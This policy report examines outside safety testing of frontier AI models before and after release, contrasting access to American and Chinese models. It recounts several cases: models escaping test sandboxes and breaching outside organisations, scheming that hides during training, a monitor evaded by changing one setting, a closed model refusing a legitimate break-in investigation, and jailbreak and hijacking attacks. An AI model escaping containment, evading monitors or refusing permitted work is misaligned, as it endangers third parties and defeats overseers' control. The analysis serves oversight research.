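# Testing rival-bloc frontier AI models only after public release

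## How outside testing before release works and which models it misses

An outside tester is a government institute, research group or firm that tests an AI model it did not build. If it finds a fault before launch, the developer can still change the product. After launch, the finding mostly affects whether other people install the model, defend against it or warn others off it. Governments are most concerned about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

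The leading American developers let outside testers examine their models before release under voluntary agreements. Government testers in the United States and Britain usually get access to Chinese models only when the public does. How much this delay matters depends a good deal on how the model is released, because developers can withdraw some releases but not others.

### What a test consists of

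A test starts when the developer gives the tester access to a near-final version of the model. The pre-release window is the period before public launch when the tester has this access and a finding can still change the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, from grey-box access, which adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole system and retrain it. Outside testers often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks.

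The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. They can obstruct testing because, when a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers can't see how much it could reveal to a determined user.

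Testing whether a model's safeguards hold is separate from testing what the model can do, and it requires attacking the version that will ship. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the Fable 5 model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. This is Anthropic's own account, written during a dispute over the model.

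CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISSI is the centre's new name) describes a chemistry test called DualChem. It has 600 questions from the company Scale AI on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure can serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale AI keeps the questions private because a model that has trained on them can score well without the skill being tested.

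Testers also look for loss of control, which happens when a model taking many steps on its own as an agent does things nobody authorised. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that UK AISI has published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, a more restricted relative of Fable 5. The methods for testing loss of control are newer than those for chemistry or hacking. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, has complained that older tests check only the outcome, such as whether the agent booked the flight, and miss what it did along the way.

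The tester then reports to the developer, which decides what to do and partly controls how much the public learns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. An outside test before release is therefore closer to confidential advice, which the developer may ignore, than to an inspection.

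A tester without early access works with the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues list the drawbacks: the product's guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and rate limits may keep the tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Most importantly, any dangerous capability is already available to the public when the tester finds it. The first two drawbacks apply to a model that stays on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the model itself for download, a late tester has lost time but can examine the model's internals in full and retrain it, which is deeper access than outside testers often get to an American model before launch.

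### The American and British arrangements

CAISI, originally called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda that give the centre access to major new models before and after their public release. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models. That figure seems to include evaluations done after launch, so it does not show how many were done before release.

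Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims, but the centre has no power to require any.

Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI still had no permanent basis in law in May and that a director had lasted four days in the job that spring. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, again lacks a permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments. If that is right, the agreements may still produce findings for developers and officials but few for anyone else.

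A second American channel opened in June under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A framework then lets developers give the federal government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Those partners may be operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days can end well before the public launch.

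The administration finalised this framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, said the process applies only to closed models, those whose developers keep tight control of them. It would therefore miss models that American or Chinese companies publish for download, and the Chinese companies would have had little reason to volunteer anyway.

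UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and tests what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain has no major developer of its own, so almost all the models the institute tests early come from companies under another government's jurisdiction.

### Who can delay a launch

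An outside tester, whether CAISI, UK AISI or a private firm, cannot delay a launch itself and can only give the developer a reason to do so.

The US government's formal position on approving model releases differs from its practice. Under Section 3(c) of the executive order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A White House official also told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasted that remark with what the government had just done to two companies.

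Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would give its next model only a limited rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". As far as the reporting shows, the government that regulates OpenAI requested the limit but did not order it, and the company agreed.

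The government went further with Anthropic, and acted after launch. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply, and it did so the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

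The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but through a transparent process set out in statute, and argued that the standard applied here would halt nearly every new frontier release. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

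This episode complicates the contrast between early and late findings. The US government had taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A finding that reached officials after launch then led to the model's withdrawal within hours, although the developer thought the evidence trivial. This was possible because the model ran on its developer's own servers and the developer was an American company. The US government has no comparable power over a developer in China.

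### What a developer can still undo at each stage

A release has stages, and the room for correction shrinks from one to the next.

The first stage is internal use, when only the developer can use the model. The developer can still retrain it, add filters, postpone the launch or drop it. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer. ITPro's report on Mythos 5.1 recalls examples from 2026, when Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organisations. A tester who arrives shortly before launch is too late to prevent that sort of harm. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly argues that government restrictions on a model just before release do nothing to slow the development that produced it.

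Some developers then release the model to a small group of users, who are easier to monitor and cut off than the public. Anthropic has offered its Mythos models to approved partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has run a similar programme for its cyber model.

The next stage is the hosted launch, in which the public uses the model through the developer's own servers. The developer can still tighten a filter, patch a weakness, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic expected to need such measures. It conceded that probably no provider could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it kept customer data on Fable 5 for 30 days to study successful attacks and shut them down. But a developer cannot undo the help the model has already given. Someone who has used it to write working attack code will still have that code after the model is withdrawn.

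A weights release publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The developer can later remove its download page or publish a safer successor, but it cannot recall the copies. People who have them can run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot apply filters or close accounts, and can retrain them to refuse less. If a tester finds a weakness before the release, the developer may be able to fix it easily, but a fix made afterward does not reach the copies already downloaded.

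When a hosted model is tested only after release, users are exposed to any flaws for some days or weeks until the developer fixes them, provided that it acts on the findings. The developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so testing after the weights are released comes too late to correct them. This matters for China because some of its leading models, including Kimi K3, are available as weights.

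### Which testers reach which models

CAISI has access to models from the five American developers, on terms those companies have accepted. UK AISI has access to many of the same models, but events in autumn 2026 showed how far that access depends on Washington. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. This was a change from Mythos 5, which Ticong noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* had also been restricted to selected American organisations, but which UK AISI had still tested. In the same weeks, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it had not lost access to all American models.

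Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies did not confirm this to ITPro, whose *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* drew on reporting by Politico. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and described the practice as standing policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

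By mid-October the White House had reportedly reversed course, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cited The Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In remarks carried by The Indian Express, he said a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed" about whether any such arrangement is permanent.

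Probably neither government has an agreement with a Chinese company to test its models before release. The companies that NIST named in its two announcements are all American, and Narayan named no Chinese model among those his institute was testing. This evidence is limited, because Narayan did not list every model under evaluation, and a developer or a government might have reasons to keep such an agreement quiet. But both governments have been keen to publicise the agreements they have, and one with a Chinese company would have been a significant diplomatic event.

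Chinese testers appear to be in a similar position before release and a worse one afterward. Anthropic named the US government and UK AISI among those who tested Fable 5 before launch. It named no Chinese body, though it didn't identify its private testers. The restriction on Mythos 5.1 and the June directive both shut out British testers as well as Chinese ones, and the directive treated allies and rivals alike as foreign nationals. Because the strongest American models are closed, a Chinese tester who waits for the public launch gets at most a paying customer's access, with guardrails and rate limits, and the US government can order even that cut off. A Western tester who has downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep and study them indefinitely.

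Most states can hardly divide frontier models into home and rival ones, because every frontier model they use is built abroad. Britain is better placed than most of them because American developers have reasons to work with its institute, but it still spent part of September waiting for another government's permission. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how access to these models is becoming a matter of national security and moving out of open politics. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that governments and companies that come to see American models as liable to sudden cut-offs may hedge by adopting Chinese ones. That would leave them relying more on the models that Western institutes get to last.

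## Three views of what is lost

Western testers usually get access to Chinese models only after release, and people who accept this still disagree about how much the delay matters. Some think it matters a great deal, because only the developer can stop or repair a release. Others think testing before release matters less than it seems, because much of the danger arises inside the company before any launch. A third group thinks the loss is real but avoidable, and wants governments to secure pre-release testing through rules for their own markets or an agreement with China.

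### The case that the loss is serious

A foreign government that learns of a serious fault can warn people, restrict the model's use at home or repair the systems the model might help to attack. Only the developer can change the model itself, so a finding is most useful while the developer can still act on it.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that period ends when the developer publishes the weights. If the model has dangerous capabilities, publication creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

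Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds a safeguard into every copy of the weights, but UK AISI considers this a weak defence because people who hold the weights can often reverse the training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, UK AISI's testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times. An early finding about an open-weight model is therefore useful mainly if it leads the developer to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private.

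Shakeel Hashim made the same case in December 2025, in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek had just published the weights of its v3.2 model. Its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, mentioned no safety testing before release. Hashim thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that some later model would be, and that someone had to notice before its weights were released. He pointed to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate widely although the original is gone.

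Hashim also argued that if outsiders can't tell whether Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities, American companies have an excuse to cut corners themselves, since they can claim that dangerous models will exist whatever they do.

Late access would matter less if Chinese developers tested their own models and published the results, because foreign governments could then read them at launch. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, looked for such results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), including nine (1.1% of all the models) whose results were available at or before launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure at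 all. SemiAnalysis accepted results on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, among other things, but did not count general statements that a company had tested its model.

The 3.6% figure may understate the coverage of important models. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 releases comprised 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then published nine smaller versions would be counted as having tested one release in ten. SemiAnalysis also included releases from as far back as 2021, when models were far weaker and there was less to test for. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the leading ones have published safety reports for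 some of their major launches.

Another SemiAnalysis finding avoids most of these problems because it concerns only the strongest models. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A foreign government therefore could not have relied on these developers' published tests to cover all three risks.

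SemiAnalysis itself cautioned that private tests may exist. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in its public documentation that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025, CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), nine of which it rated medium risk. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, so a foreign reader can't tell which model has which fault.

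A private test can still protect the public if the developer acts on it, but it gives a foreign government no warning or grounds for confidence. The SemiAnalysis figures therefore show how little outsiders can verify, but not how many faults Chinese developers find and fix on their own.

Outsiders also know little about what would make a Chinese developer hold a model back. In December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that an expert panel grading developers for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, had found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A tester who brought one of these companies an alarming result then could not have pointed to any published commitment to act on it. The panel also praised China's binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents, which in its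 view gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some points.

### The case that little is lost

The opposing case draws on an argument about AI developers in general, published in January 2025 by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger is to the customer. But a company that merely possesses a powerful AI model or runs it internally can endanger people who never use it.

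METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Someone could steal the weights. Employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, working as an agent, could pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's machines, and this could begin during training. A test in the weeks before launch does little about theft, and nothing about the other two dangers if internal use has already begun. METR wanted developers to test earlier, forecast their next models' capabilities, secure the weights, monitor internal use and disclose how they make decisions about risk.

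When METR made this argument, it was mostly about possibilities, but examples followed in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests, and a similar incident at Meta became public in August. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite these incidents in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* as reasons to put independent evaluators inside the companies.

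An embedded assessor usually works in the developer's offices, with about the same access as employees who do similar risk work. The assessor can test live systems, question staff and read internal records. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The tester found that changing a single setting on an agent's machine made the system misclassify the agent's activity, which then escaped monitoring. The system was also missing all the work that agents passed to subordinate agents, a bug that Anthropic fixed within a day. Both weaknesses were outside the model, so a tester who only sends prompts to a finished model could hardly have found them.

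In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million message board entries. But they couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

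Some faults in the model itself may also escape a test of the finished version. Charnock and colleagues cite research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing such reasoning down or learns to phrase it innocently. An assessor who can examine versions saved during training might notice signs that a tester with only the final version might miss. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, a test that depends on a public launch may never take place.

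The lag between closed and open-weight models is another reason to think little is lost by testing late. If a closed American model showed a similar capability months earlier, testers already know roughly what to expect from the Chinese one. Defenders have also had some time to prepare for the capability to appear in a model without the same safeguards. UK AISI put the recent lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, and regarded that as a short time to prepare.

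On these premises, Western governments miss little when a Chinese developer shows them nothing before launch. Early access would probably have given them a few days with a finished model that the company was already using internally. They would have learned nothing about the company's security or monitoring.

Neither of the two works behind this view draws that conclusion. METR agrees in a footnote that testing before deployment can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and says such testing is probably necessary. Charnock and colleagues also consider these tests important, and leave them out only because the tests rarely require an assessor on site.

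METR's argument can support the opposite conclusion when the developer is foreign. If much of the danger arises inside the company, outsiders need to know what goes on there, and they know little even about American companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from April 2025, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that drug companies must give the regulator detailed trial plans before and during testing, while most duties on AI developers begin only when they release a model. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about these deployments they should disclose.

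Western officials appear to have nothing comparable for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the British institute. Outsiders cannot check whether K3 did something similar inside Moonshot before its launch.

Embedded assessments could widen the difference. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting assessors. If the companies follow through, outsiders will learn much more about how American developers handle their models but no more about how Chinese developers handle theirs. A test shortly before launch would then be a small part of what outsiders know about an American model, but for a Chinese model it would still be more than they have now.

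The argument about theft also changes when a developer intends to publish its weights. METR considers training harder to reverse than deployment, because a company can end the risk from customers by taking a model off its servers, but someone may steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. This reasoning assumes a hosted launch. A company that publishes the weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken and can't get it back, so an earlier theft would mainly give the thief access sooner. METR's concern about theft is therefore also a reason to test a model before its weights are published.

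A narrower version of the view seems sound. A government with little influence over Chinese companies may do better to ask first for strong security around model weights and quick notice of incidents, since testing at launch can't provide either. Someone could accept those priorities and still think that a great deal is lost when a downloadable model is tested late.

### The case that governments can recover the window

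Chinese developers want foreign customers, and each government controls access to its own market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, written after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, proposes using this leverage to impose a market-access condition, a rule that a model may be sold, hosted or used in a country only after passing specified tests. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would apply to American and Chinese models, open and closed. A model that passed could still lose market access if later testing revealed a flaw.

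The proposal assumes that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whichever country it comes from. The article regards a rule aimed only at Chinese open-weight models as protectionism in the guise of safety. It also notes that before offering a model to the Chinese public, any developer, Chinese or foreign, must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and show that it complies with the country's content rules. Beijing could therefore hardly object in principle to an American equivalent. The article adds that NIST has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so American testers can assess Chinese models.

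The Chinese precedent is weaker than it looks. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings with Chinese regulators and found that they cover families of models and mostly miss updates. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share a single entry. China designed the system to oversee public discourse and social stability. A Chinese official could fairly reply that Washington would be demanding a test of each new version for capabilities useful in weapons or hacking, which Beijing doesn't ask of foreign companies. NIST's analysis of K3 is little evidence of whether Moonshot would submit a model before release, because American testers could do the analysis without Moonshot's help once the weights were public.

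Another limit of a market rule is that it leads to testing before release only if the developer cares more about the market than about its launch date. If Moonshot skipped the American test and published its weights anyway, the rule would keep law-abiding American companies from using the model, but a criminal could still download it.

The incentive may be getting stronger, though. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase foreign dependence, and found that the strategy had entered its money-making stage. A company that earns money from foreign customers has more to lose by failing a test than one that gives its models away.

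Just Security would ideally have a neutral international agency do the testing, with assessments that all governments would accept, and suggests inviting China to help build it. Such an agency might overcome American and Chinese developers' reluctance to give unreleased models to the rival government. But it would need China's consent, whereas the United States could impose a market rule on its own.

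Beijing might also do some of this for its own reasons. According to Ding and Anderson, China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and several Chinese developers have begun to reduce or hold back such capabilities before release. If the ban takes effect, someone will have to assess models before they are exported. Those testers would presumably be Chinese, so Western governments could gain some protection without seeing any of the results.

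### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model helps show where the views differ. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate how the quantities interact.

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and an outside test has a 20% chance of finding it. If the test finds the fault and the developer acts, the developer prevents 80% of the harm the model would cause after release if nobody did anything. If the developer doesn't act, the tester's own government has a 60% chance of taking domestic measures, which prevent 30% of the harm. Once the test has found the fault, the domestic route therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the harm on average.

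Call the chance that the developer acts on a finding *a*. The expected share of harm avoided is then:

0.20 × [*a* × 0.80 + (1 − *a*) × 0.18]

After a weights release the developer can no longer fix the copies, so *a* is zero and only the domestic route remains.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release, developer acts half the time | 0.20 × (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.18) | 9.8% |
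| Test before release, developer acts one time in ten | 0.20 × (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.18) | 4.8% |
| Test after a weights release | 0.20 × 0.18 | 3.6% |

The loss from testing late is 6.2 percentage points if the developer would have acted half the time, but only 1.2 points if it would have acted one time in ten. The general formula is 0.20 × *a* × (0.80 − 0.18), or 12.4 points multiplied by *a*, the probability that the developer would have acted. Two people who agree about everything else, including that nobody can recall the weights, can therefore still disagree about the loss because one of them expects a Chinese developer to ignore a Western institute.

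The model also separates the effect of delay from the effect of irreversibility. Suppose the test comes shortly after a hosted launch, and a tenth of the harm has occurred before anyone acts. The developer can still repair the AI system, so the harm avoided falls by a tenth, from 9.8% to 8.8%. With these numbers, if the weights are released instead, the harm avoided falls to 3.6%, even without counting any harm from delay.

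Some releases fall between the two. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security. For those 11 days, outsiders could try the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

Having the weights may help a late tester find more. If it raised the chance of finding the fault from 20% to 27%, a late test would avoid about 4.9% of the harm, slightly more than an early test whose findings the developer usually ignores. The late tester would need about a 54% chance of finding the fault to match an early test whose findings the developer acts on half the time. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, so even 20% may be too high for a short test through prompts alone.

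The assumption that developer action avoids 80% of the harm may be too generous as well. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data from one model's training, yet the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, but the result suggests removing a capability is difficult. If developer action avoided only 40% of the harm, an early test with a developer that acts half the time would avoid 5.8% of it, and late testing would avoid 2.2 percentage points less than early testing, instead of 6.2 points less.

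Domestic measures can't make up the difference, because raising their probability from 60% to 100% lifts the result of a late test only from 3.6% to 6.0%. The measures may also achieve less than the assumed 30%. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that a House committee warned in 2012 of the danger from Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, and that American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked.

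METR is concerned with harm that arises before release, which the 100% leaves out. If half of all harm came from theft or internal use, each figure would halve as a share of the total, and the 6.2-point loss would become 3.1 points. The early test would still avoid nearly three times as much harm as the late one. A market rule works mainly by raising *a*. If it made a reluctant developer act half the time instead of one time in ten, the harm avoided would rise by about five points, provided the developer still submitted its model for testing.

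The model includes only harm, so it leaves out what people lose when a developer removes a capability or withholds an AI model. According to Just Security, an American closed model refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in because it misclassified the requests as hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

### The facts on which the views turn

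Better evidence on these questions would narrow the disagreement:

- How often do developers change, delay or drop a model because of an outsider's finding, and would a Chinese developer do so for a Western institute?
- How soon do outside testers reach Chinese models, and do they get there while the developer can still withhold the weights?
- Do testers who have the weights find serious faults that a short test before release would miss?
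- How much of a dangerous capability can a developer remove from a model that others will be able to retrain?
- How much preparation time do defenders get from seeing a similar capability first in a closed model, and do they use it?
- When a finding comes late, how often do governments, companies and users act on it, and how much harm does that avoid?
- How much of the total harm comes from theft and internal use, which a test at launch can't prevent?
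- Would Chinese developers submit to a test before launch to keep access to a foreign market, and would both governments trust the same tester?

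## Whether tests before release change what developers ship

For several years, the leading American developers have let outsiders test some of their models before launch, so their record is the best available evidence of what testing before release achieves. Outside testers have repeatedly found weaknesses that developers then fixed, but the tests don't appear to have stopped a launch.

### How long testers get

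The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of serious risks. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed, mostly in system cards and METR's reports. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude and checked only some entries against the original sources, so the figures below are second-hand. The last column gives their approximate length in working days.

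| Model | Launch | Tester | Documented period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | under 5 |
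| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 working days, though GPT-5's comes closest. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch on 7 August, but its evaluation took three weeks and it's unclear whether METR kept access until the launch. CAISI had one week for each of the two Opus models.

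When time is short, a tester may have to forgo a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments. Readers of the system card could learn that Apollo had been involved, but not whether the model was deceptive.

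Developers have some defence. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also recommends 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems". UK AISI had tested Opus 4.5 less than three months before Opus 4.6, so it presumably had many of its tests ready. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model, but said the process behind it was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable successor.

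The table may not be typical either, because many developers disclose that outsiders tested a model but not for how long. But it does fit what testers report. Some told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

The time left between testing and launch also matters. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended about four days before launch, including a weekend. A developer can adjust a filter in that time but could hardly retrain a large model and test it again. A finding that called for retraining would therefore force it to choose between postponing the launch and releasing the model with the fault. Testers who share results during testing give the developer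 more time, and the best-documented repairs came from testing done this way.

### What outside testers found and developers repaired

In September 2025, NIST (2025) said CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. It left the details to the two companies, which had each published an account on 12 September. UK AISI welcomed both accounts.

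The most fully described repair was to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which slips the agent instructions from someone other than its user, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

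This is the fastest repair on record, but it is weak evidence about testing before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released product and probably found the flaws only then. The case mainly shows that a developer can quickly repair a hosted product, even after launch, when a competent tester reports a flaw.

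UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse is better evidence about testing before release. It began in May 2025 and ran through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some showed that users could get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to prevent this. Others led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check for harmful requests and answers) or change how it enforced its rules against users. OpenAI said that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably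 have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. UK AISI also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

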